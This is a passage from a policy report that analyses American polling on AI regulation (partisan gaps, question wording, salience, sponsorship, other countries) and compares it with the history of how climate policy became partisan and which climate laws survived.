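where $p$ is the share of each party giving the answer, $n$ is the number of people asked, and $d$ is the design effect, a penalty for weighting the sample. Annenberg's summer survey had 643 Democrats, 515 Republicans and a design effect of 1.67, which gives about 7 points. The gap of 22 points could therefore plausibly be anything from 15 to 29, and the spring gap of 24 was no different from it. Polls with fewer respondents are rougher still.

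### Which questions divide the parties

The size of the gap between the parties depends heavily on the question. A poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found in September 2026 that about eight in ten adults, including most people in both parties, thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that in the same poll about three-quarters of Democrats and only about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Fox News (2026) similarly found that nearly as many Republicans as Democrats put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, but six in ten Democrats wanted to co-ordinate with other countries while six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone.

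In this table, a plus sign means that more Democrats than Republicans gave the answer.

| Answer | Poll | Sample | Dem. % | Rep. % | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC via Los Angeles Times, Sept 2026 | Adults | About 75 | About 50 | +20 to +25 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 1,320 adults | 80 | 58 | +22 |
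| US should co-ordinate with other countries | Fox News, May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | About 60 | About 40 | About +20 |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | Pew Research Center, Feb 2026 | 5,119 adults | 74 | 61 | +13 |
| Little or no confidence in US firms to develop AI responsibly | Pew Research Center, Feb 2026 | 5,119 adults | 65 | 53 | +12 |
| More concerned than excited | Pew via Roser, June 2026 | 3,488 adults | 56 | 49 | +7 |
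| Public interest before innovation | Fox News, May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | 83 | 77 | +6 |
| AI should be strictly regulated | Rutgers, July–Aug 2026 | 5,154 adults, not a random sample | 62 | 57 | +5 |
| Reputation of OpenAI | Axios Harris via The Washington Times, 2026 | Americans | – | – | −12 |
| Very important that the US leads in AI | Pew, June 2026 | 3,488 adults | 34 | 54 | −20 |

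The last row comes from Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), and "very important" there includes "extremely important".

People in both parties are worried about AI, and most want rules for it. They disagree more about the pace of development, foreign partners and the race with China, the questions on which President Trump has taken a clear side. These disagreements are a bigger problem for supporters of an international treaty on frontier AI than for supporters of a domestic testing law.

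The partisan gap also depends on the kind of harm. Annenberg asked the same people, in the same words, whether AI would have a negative effect on various parts of life. The gap was 21 points for the environment and 16 for jobs, but only 9 each for children's safety online and privacy. Democrats and Republicans have argued about the environment and labour for decades, so complaints about AI that resemble those arguments seem to divide people along the same lines. Environmental harm was the most mobilising message in Social Change Lab's British trial, but an American campaign that used it would be choosing the most partisan of these four harms.

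In late May and early June 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points. AP-NORC later asked nearly the same question and found a gap of more than 20 points. The parties may have moved apart over the summer, as leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown and Trump resisted one. But the difference could also come from the polls' methods, because YouGov draws its respondents from people who sign up to take surveys and the two organisations worded the question differently. The two polls therefore cannot establish a trend.

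Findings on strict regulation need similar caution. In April 2025, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025) found support for it among 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, but they report that party made no significant difference once they adjusted for other characteristics, including ideology. Since most conservatives are Republicans and most liberals are Democrats, adjusting for ideology removes much of what people mean by a party difference. The unadjusted 12-point gap is more useful to a senator because it compares Democrats and Republicans as they are.

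The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans in the spring survey thought Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have done a better job than he had on AI regulation. This 65-point gap was the smallest for any issue in the survey, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. But it was far larger than the 24-point gap between the same people over whether the government had done too little. Naming two politicians invites people to answer as partisans, whatever the issue. Matching questions about climate change would provide a better comparison, but a limited search found no survey from these months that asked them.

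Neither party has clearly won the public's trust on AI yet. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on the issue, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own side was better equipped to handle it. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, published in the same month, reports a significant Democratic advantage among voters. Both findings can be true if many people who trust neither party would still pick the Democrats when pressed.

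### How wording creates opinions

Polls about AI agree much more on the direction of opinion than on its strength. Roser compared five random-sample surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. Gallup, which let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, found that 39% thought it did more harm, 9% thought it did more good and 52% chose the middle option. Quinnipiac University, which did not offer that option, found 55% for harm and 34% for good. If both surveys had polled the same people, removing the middle option would have added 16 points to the harm side and 25 to the good side. People who choose the middle option may therefore be friendlier to AI than those who take a side, which Gallup's four-to-one ratio of harm to good does not show.

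Offering a "not sure" option has a similar effect. When Pew asked about the speed of AI, 16% chose that option, while 63% thought the pace too fast, 19% about right and 2% too slow. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% answered "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", so almost no one was recorded as unsure. The "too fast" share was nearly the same in both polls.

Pollsters who ask people to agree or disagree with a statement face a further problem, called acquiescence: some respondents agree with almost anything. A pollster can estimate how many by giving half the sample a statement and the other half its opposite. Suppose a share $a$ of people always agree, and a share $t$ of everyone else sincerely holds the first view. Agreement with the two statements will then be

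$$A = a+(1-a)\,t \qquad\qquad A' = a+(1-a)(1-t)$$

Adding them gives $a = A + A' - 1$. If, to invent some figures, 70% agree that the government should regulate AI strictly and 45% agree that it should leave AI alone, then 15% of people are agreeing out of habit. Among the rest, support for strict rules is $(0.70-0.15)/0.85$, or about 65%. A majority survives, but opposition is 35% and not the 30% that the first statement alone would imply. (The sum assumes that everybody else has an opinion, which is generous.)

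Toscano and Stone (2026) give a likely example in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*. They showed American voters quotations from public figures without naming the speakers. Senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against "the working man" won 44% agreement, and the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that AI may be the best thing our civilisation has ever created won 32%. Only 8% of the voters in the survey had chosen "exciting" to describe AI, so probably not all of the 32% sincerely shared Andreessen's view.

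Questions that mention only one side of a trade-off produce larger majorities than questions that make people consider its downside. In December 2025, eight in ten voters told Fox News that they preferred careful development to rapid development aimed at staying ahead of countries like China. In September 2026, a Politico poll asked more bluntly whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that Americans were split, even though 63% thought there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. A senator who read only the first poll would expect far more support for a pause than the second suggests.

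Many of these opinions are also loosely held. Annenberg asked the same people twice whether AI would be good or bad for the country, and their two answers had a correlation of 0.64. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. The figure excludes about one person in eight, mostly people who were unsure in at least one interview. The national total barely changed because shifts toward optimism and pessimism largely cancelled out. People's reports of how often they used AI had a correlation of 0.66, so their opinions about AI were roughly as stable as their reported use.

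In the same survey, only 1% were unsure whether the government had done too little, too much or the right amount about AI. But when Annenberg asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, a third did not know. When Fox News asked voters who should regulate AI, 28% chose the technology industry itself, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. People want someone to act but have given much less thought to who should do it or how, leaving politicians and companies a good deal of freedom to decide what "regulation" will mean.

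### Measuring how much people care

None of the questions so far measures salience, which pollsters have several ways of estimating.

The easiest way to measure priority is to ask about AI alone. In a May 2026 Fox News poll that did this, 77% of voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent. They did not have to choose between AI and other issues, and might have called many of those urgent too.

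Choosing from a list makes people compare their worries to some extent. Toscano and Stone gave parents a list of worries about their children's future and let them choose several. Health came first with 51%, then crime with 50% and schools with 47%. AI's effect on job prospects got 38%, the same as the country's political direction, and climate change got 21%. The AI figure is high for a worry that few parents had heard of four years earlier. But the survey covered only one danger from AI, and parents who worry about chatbots may have chosen the separate item on technology and childhood.

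An open-ended question is an even harder test, because people have to think of the issue unprompted. Gallup's "most important problem" question is open-ended, and only about 1% of respondents named computers or technology, though Wlezien's objection to that question still applies.

The shares fall from 77% to 38% to 1% as the competition grows, although the three questions differ in subject as well as format. The agree-or-disagree items that campaigners like to quote resemble the first question. Toscano and Stone report that about 80% of voters want Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harm to children. This is good evidence that a liability law would offend few people, but it does little to show that a senator who blocked it would lose votes.

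Researchers can estimate the weight itself from people's choices. They describe pairs of invented candidates who differ at random on AI, taxes, abortion and other issues, and ask people which candidate they would vote for. If sharing a voter's position on AI raises a candidate's chance of being chosen by 3 points and sharing their position on prices raises it by 12, AI carries a quarter of the weight that prices do. This method comes closest to measuring the $b$ in Wlezien's model, since nobody has to report how much they care. However, it shows only how people would vote if they knew where candidates stood on AI, and many voters in real elections do not know.

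Democrats and Republicans can also differ in how much AI matters to their vote. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that in the NBC exit poll of November 2026, 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That 26-point gap is bigger than almost every difference of opinion in the table. A Republican in Congress may therefore have voters who mostly want more regulation but mostly vote on other issues, which would let him oppose a bill with little risk of losing votes even though the polls look bipartisan.

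### Who pays for the poll

Organisations with a stake in AI policy commission many of these surveys. The AI Policy Institute, a Washington group that campaigns for tighter rules, found in June 2026 that 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans would support a formal government review of the most advanced models before wide release (Star-Telegram, *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*). Toscano and Stone work with the Institute for Family Studies, which has publicly opposed federal pre-emption of state AI laws. They tried to word their questions neutrally, and some respondents accused them of favouring the industry.

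On the other side, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours technological progress, found in *Americans want to feel in control of AI* that 42% of voters expect AI to be more helpful and 39% more harmful. Quinnipiac, a university pollster with no obvious stake, found harm ahead by 21 points. Different wording or samples might explain the gap, but a reader who saw only one of these polls would get a very different idea of public opinion from a reader who saw only the other.

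A sponsor can usually skew a poll without falsifying anything, by choosing which policies to ask about, leaving out their costs and publishing only the helpful answers. The best check is whether independent pollsters get similar results, and the AI Policy Institute does fairly well on it. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) commissioned a telephone poll of 1,000 likely voters in Georgia in October and found that 61% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats wanted the government to do more to regulate AI, instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves. The Republican majority therefore also appears in a poll that campaigners didn't sponsor, though the institute's poll shows a smaller partisan gap than the newspaper's or Annenberg's.

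A more recent survey deserves more suspicion. Hart Research questioned 3,011 likely Democratic primary voters in six states between 26 October and 3 November 2026. According to *美 민주당 지지층, 차기 대선 후보에 "AI 기업 선거자금 거부해야"*, an article in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo based on an Axios report, 88% wanted their next presidential candidate to promise a comprehensive AI law in the first year, and 83% wanted the candidate to refuse money from AI companies. Strategists heard the results at an event hosted by a group that supports regulation. Few people would object to a candidate having a plan, and these voters were not asked what the new president should postpone to carry it out. Still, if candidates believe the figures, AI regulation could become a Democratic promise before Republicans have settled on a position.

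How a poll finds respondents can matter as much as who sponsors it. Roser left out polls that rely on volunteers, citing one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, whereas Pew found 3% when it asked a randomly recruited panel. The Rutgers survey also used a non-random sample, so its finding that the parties swapped places would be weak evidence alone. Pew's random samples showed a shift in the same direction, which makes the finding easier to believe.

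### Opinion in other countries

Americans are more concerned about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*). Concern does not always come with demand for rules, so an experiment in seven countries gives a better idea of what people elsewhere want.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. They showed people pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies took charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People had to choose one proposal from each pair, so they could not approve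 of everything.

Safety mattered most to respondents. A proposal that put safety first won about 56% of the time, against 44% for one that put innovation first. Government control and international rules each had an advantage only about a quarter as large as this 12-point gap. The true preference for safety was probably stronger than the gap suggests. If the researchers drew each feature independently, both proposals had the same priority in half of the pairs, and the safety-first proposal must have won about 62% of the time in the other half.

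Left–right ideology made no significant difference to these preferences. This is encouraging for people who hope to keep AI out of party politics, but respondents judged proposals that had no politicians' names attached. Support for international governance was weakest in the two countries that matter most to a treaty on frontier AI. American respondents had no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones, while most of the other publics in the study favoured international governance.

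An older German survey found that politics mattered more. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people from June 2023. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought the EU's planned AI rules were too strict, too lax or about right. The study measured politics by voting intention, whereas Lundgren and Tallberg used a left–right scale. If a party has a distinctive position on technology, its voters could differ from everyone else without changing the average difference between left and right, so it would help if surveys outside the United States asked about both voting intention and left–right position.

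## How climate policy became partisan, and which laws passed anyway

In the late 1990s, about half of Democrats and half of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By March 2026, the shares were 82% and 28%, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* Some climate laws that passed quietly did not last, and one of the most durable, in Britain, followed a loud public campaign. This history therefore supports quiet lawmaking less than campaigners who want to keep AI out of party politics might expect.

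### Before the parties divided

Global warming became a national issue in June 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee during a heatwave that it had begun. Politicians in both parties promised to act. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, signed the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992, and the Senate approved it that year without a roll call. The convention set no binding limit on emissions.

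Politicians in both parties opposed binding limits. In 1993 Bill Clinton, a Democrat, proposed a tax on the energy content of fuels, and senators from his own party helped stop it. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 for the Byrd–Hagel resolution, sponsored by a Democrat from coal-mining West Virginia and a Republican from Nebraska. Senators advised the president not to sign any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or that limited emissions from rich countries but not developing ones. That December, negotiators in Japan agreed the Kyoto Protocol, which limited only rich countries' emissions. Clinton's administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

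A partisan gap can't explain why the Senate was so hostile to Kyoto, because voters barely differed by party at the time and senators from both parties voted the same way on this resolution. Low polarisation can also mean that both parties agree to do nothing.

The argument over the treaty did start to divide voters by party, though. Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser surveyed Americans before and after the White House promoted the treaty in autumn 1997. Overall opinion hardly changed, but strong Democrats moved towards Clinton's position while strong Republicans did not.

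### How the gap grew

Some Republicans still wanted limits on emissions. John McCain, a Republican senator from Arizona, and the Democrat Joe Lieberman forced Senate votes on two bills to cap them, which got 43 votes in 2003 and 38 in 2005. *Naming the Problem* (Skocpol 2013) treats the next two years as the turning point. Al Gore's climate documentary, *An Inconvenient Truth*, reached cinemas in 2006. It won an Academy Award in early 2007, in the same month that the UN's climate panel called warming "unequivocal". The share of Americans who worried a great deal about global warming rose from 26% in March 2004 to 41% in March 2007.

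Accounts differ on whether Republicans shared in that rise. Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, finds that concern grew in both parties until mid-2007, though Republicans were always less worried. According to a post on the website Big Think, Gallup's figures after the film showed that concern rose further among Democrats, while the great majority of Republicans were unmoved. Both accounts could be true if Republican concern rose a little from a low level.

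Fox News, the main television channel for conservatives, then changed its climate coverage. Frederick Mayer, whose research Skocpol uses, counted 39 climate stories on Fox in 2006 and 190 in 2007. On 2 February 2007 the channel reported the UN panel's findings straightforwardly, but that evening it began to feature critics who said politics had distorted the science. Mayer found no more straightforward reports after that. Republican scepticism rose sharply over the following year. McCain, who was now seeking his party's presidential nomination, stopped sponsoring climate bills.

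The table shows the partisan gap alongside these and later events. The Pew figures come from *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026). The figures for the 1990s and 2008 are rounded and come from the sociologist Riley Dunlap's analysis of Gallup data.

| Date | Events | Answer | Dem. % | Rep. % | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
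| Late 1990s | Byrd–Hagel, Kyoto | Effects have begun (Gallup) | About 50 | About 50 | Near 0 |
| 2001 | Bush rejects Kyoto | Humans are the main cause (Gallup) | 72 | 52 | 20 |
| 2008 | Two years after Gore's film | Effects have begun (Gallup) | About 75 | About 40 | About 35 |
| 2016 | Trump's first election | Humans are the main cause (Pew) | 66 | 20 | 46 |
| 2022 | Inflation Reduction Act | Humans are the main cause (Pew) | 77 | 24 | 53 |
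| 2023 | The year after the Act | Humans are the main cause (Pew) | 73 | 19 | 54 |
| 2026 | After Congress partly undid the Act | Humans are the main cause (Pew) | 75 | 21 | 54 |
| 2026 | The same | Humans are the main cause (Gallup) | 90 | 28 | 62 |
| 2026 | The same | Effects have begun (Gallup) | 82 | 28 | 54 |

Only rows with the same question and pollster are comparable. Pew lets people answer that there is no solid evidence of warming or that they are not sure. It also counts independents who lean towards a party as that party's supporters, whereas Gallup reports independents separately.

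On Gallup's question about whether the effects of global warming have begun, roughly two-thirds of today's gap between Democrats and Republicans already existed in 2008. Barack Obama's presidency, the 2009 climate bill and the Tea Party protests all came later, so none of them can have started it. The passage of a big partisan climate law in 2022 did not noticeably widen the gap either, perhaps because it had little room left to grow. Some of the long-run growth could also reflect people changing parties rather than changing their views on climate.

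### Industry-funded doubt

Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) describes how a few prominent physicists, some of whom had earlier disputed the dangers of tobacco smoke or acid rain, cast doubt on climate science with help from industry and conservative think tanks. The sociologist Robert Brulle later identified 91 organisations that opposed climate action and whose combined income averaged just over $900 million a year from 2003 to 2010. They spent far less than that on climate, because many also worked on taxes, welfare and other subjects.

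Organised doubt began around 1989, but Republican and Democratic voters did not start to diverge until nearly a decade later, so organised doubt can't by itself explain why Republicans became receptive when they did. Skocpol argues that Fox and talk radio made the difference by repeating arguments from think-tank books to a mass audience every day, though she acknowledges that researchers often can't tell whether media outlets shape their audience's beliefs or echo them.

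The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that often criticises mainstream environmentalists, disputes the emphasis on denial. It argues that coverage in conservative outlets was more mixed than people remember, and that Republicans mostly heard about the dangers of climate change from politicians they already opposed.

### Party cues

In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) measured climate scepticism using nearly 200 opinion polls and used software to find messages from each party's politicians in news stories. Scepticism among Republicans rose after Democrats sent more messages in favour of climate science. Big Think reports that the messages consistently came before the change in opinion, and that changes in opinion did not predict later messages.

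Statisticians call this sort of check a Granger test. If $S_t$ is Republican scepticism in quarter $t$ and $D_t$ is the number of Democratic cues in the news, the model is

$$S_t = a + \sum_{k}\beta_k S_{t-k} + \sum_{k}\gamma_k D_{t-k} + e_t$$

The $\beta$ terms measure how strongly past scepticism predicts present scepticism, and $e_t$ is the part the model does not explain. If the $\gamma$ terms are not zero, past Democratic cues improve the prediction. Researchers then swap $S$ and $D$ to test whether scepticism also predicts cues.

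The test shows the order in which cues and opinion changed, but that doesn't prove that one caused the other. Merkley and Stecula's quarterly data ran from 2001 to 2014, so they had at most 56 observations, and a third event could have affected both cues and opinion. For example, a new climate bill might lead Democrats to give speeches one month and coal companies to buy advertisements the next. This is a real possibility, because *Time to Wake Up* (2021), a study of speeches in Congress from 1996 to 2015, found that attention to climate there responded to news and outside events. Merkley and Stecula therefore also ran an experiment in which 3,000 people read about the scientific consensus along with a cue from a Republican or a Democrat. The results supported the idea that some people react against the other party's politicians.

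*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) compares American conservatives' scepticism about climate change with their scepticism about evolution. Following the news strongly predicted their doubts about climate change but had no relation to their doubts about evolution, which politicians discuss much less. A general distrust of science would not produce that difference.

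An earlier study by Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins seems to point the other way. They found that Democrats' statements about the climate threat raised public concern, while Republican votes and arguments against environmental bills lowered it. But their index did not separate the parties, so Democratic statements could have raised average concern while also widening the gap between Republicans and everyone else. For example, if those statements raised concern by 6 points among the 60% of people who are not Republicans and lowered it by 3 points among the 40% who are, average concern would rise by 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 3 = 2.4 points, and the gap between the two groups would widen by 9.

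Politicians also divided before their voters did, as the theory of party cues predicts. Skocpol calculates that by the mid-2000s Republican legislators were voting against environmental priorities close to 90% of the time. Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* notes that voters had diverged much less than legislators in their support for environmental spending. According to *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021), voters also take signals from the partisan media they choose.

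### Dislike of the remedies

If Republicans doubted climate change because they disliked taxes and regulation, a market-based remedy should have reduced their doubts. Cap and trade was meant to be such a remedy. The government limits total emissions, issues permits up to that limit and lets companies trade them, so the firms that can cut pollution most cheaply make most of the cuts. George H. W. Bush signed a law in 1990 that used this method against acid rain, and McCain's climate bills used it too.

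Republican leaders abandoned cap and trade. Mitt Romney had been open to it as governor of Massachusetts, turned against it during the 2008 primaries, and by the 2012 campaign was questioning whether human activity contributed to warming. The policy had changed much less than his party had, so dislike of the policy can't by itself explain when Republicans turned against it. That dislike probably helps explain opponents' arguments, since they warned about taxes, jobs and household bills in their 2009 advertisements.

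People's views on climate policy also do not always match their beliefs about climate change. Kennedy and Pula report that 54% of Republicans support American participation in international efforts on climate change, though only 21% think humans are the main cause of warming. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that most Republicans accepted that climate change was happening, but that ordinary voters and politicians tended to support whatever their own party proposed.

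### Opponents in both parties

In *Carbon Captured* (2020), Matto Mildenberger compares the United States, Australia and Norway and argues that polluting industries have "double representation". Their owners influence parties of the right and their workers' unions influence parties of the left, so opponents of climate policy have access to whichever side is in power.

This explains much of what party cues do not, including why the Senate was unanimous in 1997, before voters had divided, and why 44 House Democrats voted against the climate bill in 2009. It does little to explain why Republican voters stopped believing that the climate was changing.

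In *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020), Leah Stokes studied state renewable energy laws and found that, besides lobbying officials, electric utilities and fossil-fuel companies funded primary challengers, worked through party organisations and paid for campaigns to change public opinion. She argues that opponents who find they are losing to a policy create some of the polarisation around it.

The evidence suggests that organised interests kept binding limits weak under both parties, while signals from politicians and partisan media determined when voters divided. Industry supplied many of the arguments for doubt. The case is weakest for dislike of the remedies as a separate cause, because Republicans had accepted much the same remedy a few years earlier.

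### The failed bill of 2009–10

Advocates of cap and trade had their best chance after the 2008 election, when Democrats controlled the presidency and both chambers of Congress. In January 2009 the US Climate Action Partnership, a coalition of large companies and environmental groups, published a detailed plan for such a system. Its members hoped business support would bring Republican votes. The House passed a bill by 219 to 212 that June, but in July 2010 Harry Reid, the Democratic leader in the Senate, gave up on passing one there because no version could get near 60 votes.

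Skocpol blames the climate bill's failure on a strategy that relied on bargaining among insiders and had little organised public support. She compares it with the campaign for Obama's health law, which had a national coalition of unions, consumer groups and nurses. In the summer of 2009, members of the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement that eventually had about 900 local groups, confronted Democrats at public meetings over both bills. The health campaign could eventually send its own supporters to these meetings, while the climate campaign relied mostly on advertisements.

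She argues that by then Republican senators feared their own primary voters more than they valued the opinion of business. One of her examples is Mike Castle of Delaware, a Republican who had supported cap and trade in the House and lost a Senate primary to a Tea Party candidate. He lost in September 2010, after Reid had given up on the bill, so his defeat helps explain Republicans' later silence better than it explains the bill's failure. But by the time Reid gave up, the Tea Party had already ended the careers of Bob Bennett in Utah and Bob Inglis in South Carolina.

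Eric Pooley replied in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed*. He had written a book about the campaign and then joined the Environmental Defense Fund, one of the coalition's main members. He argues that the alliance with business was the main reason the House passed the bill. In his account, the alliance's members always knew they needed public pressure too, but had no time to build a movement before the opportunity was gone. He puts more blame on Obama, who prioritised health care, and on oil companies, which joined the opposition in force that summer.

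Joe Romm, a climate blogger, argued in Grist that the decisive mistake was not using reconciliation, the Senate's simple-majority process for budget measures. Reid told two leaders of the coalition in March 2009 that he might pass the climate bill that way, but Jim Rogers of Duke Energy and Fred Krupp of the Environmental Defense Fund talked him out of it. Mother Jones' *Is Cap and Trade To Blame* (2010) had also blamed the 60-vote rule more than the bill's design.

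Skocpol answered in Grist's *Learning from the cap and trade debate* that more than two dozen Democratic senators had voted in April 2009 to forbid the 51-vote route for climate legislation. They did not want to choose between their party and their states' industries. This answers Romm well, and his own story about Rogers and Krupp also supports her. According to Pooley's book, Rogers, the campaign's business partner, valued the 60-vote threshold as insurance that the bill would suit his company, so he was defending the rule that stopped it.

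It is harder to show that Skocpol's alternative would have worked. She wanted a network of organisations with members across the country, and later proposed returning 75–80% of the revenue from a carbon price to citizens in annual cheques. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* agrees with her that business no longer had the most influence among Republicans. If so, a movement of unions, churches and community groups might have had just as little influence on them. It could more plausibly have persuaded reluctant Democrats to use the 51-vote route.

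### Laws that passed anyway

Congress later passed several climate laws, some with far more conflict than others. The American Innovation and Manufacturing Act of December 2020 requires an 85% cut by 2036 in the production and use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that trap far more heat than the same weight of carbon dioxide. The Energy Act of 2020 authorised about $35 billion, mostly for energy research and demonstration projects. Congressional leaders attached both to a large bill that funded the government and provided pandemic relief. The bill passed the Senate 92 to 6, and President Trump signed it.

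The HFC law also had the support of powerful American chemical companies, which had developed replacement refrigerants and stood to gain from a national phase-down. Honeywell makes one of these refrigerants in Louisiana, and John Kennedy, a Republican senator from the state, co-sponsored the measure. In September 2022 the Senate voted 69 to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour, to ratify the Kigali Amendment, which makes similar cuts an international obligation under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. Senators first agreed unanimously that China should no longer be treated as a developing country, the same complaint that had united the Senate in 1997.

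The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 was much larger and had no Republican support. Democrats used reconciliation, as Romm had wanted in 2009, and the vice-president broke a 50–50 tie. The law offered roughly $370 billion in tax credits and other support for clean energy, electric cars and home improvements. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, and Joe Manchin, a senator from West Virginia, settled its final terms in private talks. An insider bargain can evidently work if it needs only one party's votes.

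Congress split entirely along party lines over this law, yet polls a year after it passed found that most Americans had heard little or nothing about it. People who call it a noisy law, as many do, are confusing polarisation with public attention. The useful comparison is therefore between laws that both parties supported and laws that only one did.

States acted earlier, and many required electricity companies to get a minimum share of their power from renewable sources. Legislators of both parties often supported these rules when few voters were paying attention. George W. Bush signed one in Texas in 1999 as part of a law on competition in the electricity market, and Ohio's legislature passed another almost unanimously in 2008.

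Presidents also acted without Congress. In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally concluded that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This endangerment finding gave the agency legal grounds to limit emissions from vehicles, and later from power plants, under the Clean Air Act of 1970.

### How long they lasted

| Measure | Support when adopted | What happened next |
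|---|---|---|
| Texas renewable standard, 1999 | Both parties | Legislature ended the requirement in 2023, after 24 years |
| Ohio renewable standard, 2008 | Nearly unanimous | Legislature froze it after 6 years and cut it back after 11 |
| Endangerment finding, 2009 | No vote in Congress | EPA repealed it after 16 years |
| HFC law, 2020 | Both parties | EPA proposed in 2025 to delay some deadlines, but the statute stayed |
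| Energy Act, 2020 | Both parties | Most of its spending authority ran only to 2025 |
| Kigali Amendment, 2022 | All Democrats who voted, 21 Republicans | President Trump left it in place in 2025 |
| Inflation Reduction Act, 2022 | Democrats only | Congress partly repealed it after less than 3 years |

The number of years a law has lasted is a poor measure of its durability, because a law is in little danger while its supporters govern. The fairest comparison is between the HFC law and the Inflation Reduction Act, which were both in force when Republicans took control of the presidency and both houses of Congress in January 2025. Congress left the HFC law alone, but by 4 July Trump had signed a budget law that ended the Inflation Reduction Act's tax credits for electric cars and home improvements and set early deadlines for new wind and solar projects to qualify. The budget law kept the credits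 for nuclear power, geothermal energy and batteries. It passed the Senate by 51 votes to 50, the same margin as the Inflation Reduction Act.

Cross-party support is only one possible reason the HFC law survived while the Inflation Reduction Act's energy tax credits were cut. The HFC law also had industry support, cost consumers little and would have taken 60 Senate votes to repeal, whereas Congress can create or repeal tax credits by simple majority through reconciliation. The Inflation Reduction Act had beneficiaries too, many of them in Republican districts. A group of 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending the energy tax credits in March 2025. Local investment may have saved some provisions, but most of the signatories still voted for their party's main bill, which cut the credits.

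A renewable standard that passes quietly can still be weakened if opponents organise later, as happened in Ohio. Stokes describes a "fog of enactment", in which neither side knows at first how much a new law will matter. Companies that let a standard pass may attack it once it starts to cost them money. Ohio's 2019 law, which cut the standard and subsidised two nuclear plants, came out of a bribery scheme worth about $60 million. The utility FirstEnergy financed the scheme, and the state's House speaker went to prison for his part in it. In Texas, the standard lasted long enough for wind power to become a large industry that no longer needed it, so its repeal changed little.

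In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States out of the 1992 climate convention, even though a Republican president had signed it and the Senate had approved it without opposition.

The endangerment finding lasted through Trump's first term, but in his second the EPA repealed it on 12 February 2026, along with all federal limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles. Trump called the policy "a giant scam", but the agency relied mainly on a legal argument (Nilsen, *Trump repeals EPA's ability to regulate climate pollution*, 2026). It claimed that the Clean Air Act gives it no power to set vehicle standards to protect the global climate. A federal appeals court had upheld the finding in 2012 (National Law Review, *In a Significant Step Towards Deregulation, EPA Repeals 2009 Endangerment Finding*, 2026).

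The repeal is now before the same court. Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding* describes one suit by 17 health and environmental groups and another by a coalition that includes 24 states. *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding* (Lotshaw, 2026) reports that on 5 October 2026 a panel of judges refused young plaintiffs' request to suspend the repeal during the case. The vehicle limits therefore remained repealed that month, though the court could still restore the finding. The EPA left its standards for power plants to a separate decision, as Mondaq's *9 Questions About EPA's Rescission Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding* explains.

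Laws also differ in how much they cut emissions while in force. The EPA expected the HFC phase-down to avoid emissions equivalent to about 4.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050, or an average of around 160 million tonnes a year. In most models, the Inflation Reduction Act cuts emissions by several hundred million tonnes in 2030. A partisan law that loses half its effect could therefore still cut emissions more than a cross-party law that remains fully in force.

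### A public campaign without a party split

Britain passed its Climate Change Act in 2008 after a period of intense public attention to climate change. The environmental group Friends of the Earth had campaigned for such a law since 2005, and David Cameron, the new Conservative leader, was using the environment to show that his party had changed. The Labour government did not want to look less ambitious, so the parties competed over who would do more. The House of Commons passed the bill by 463 votes to 3.

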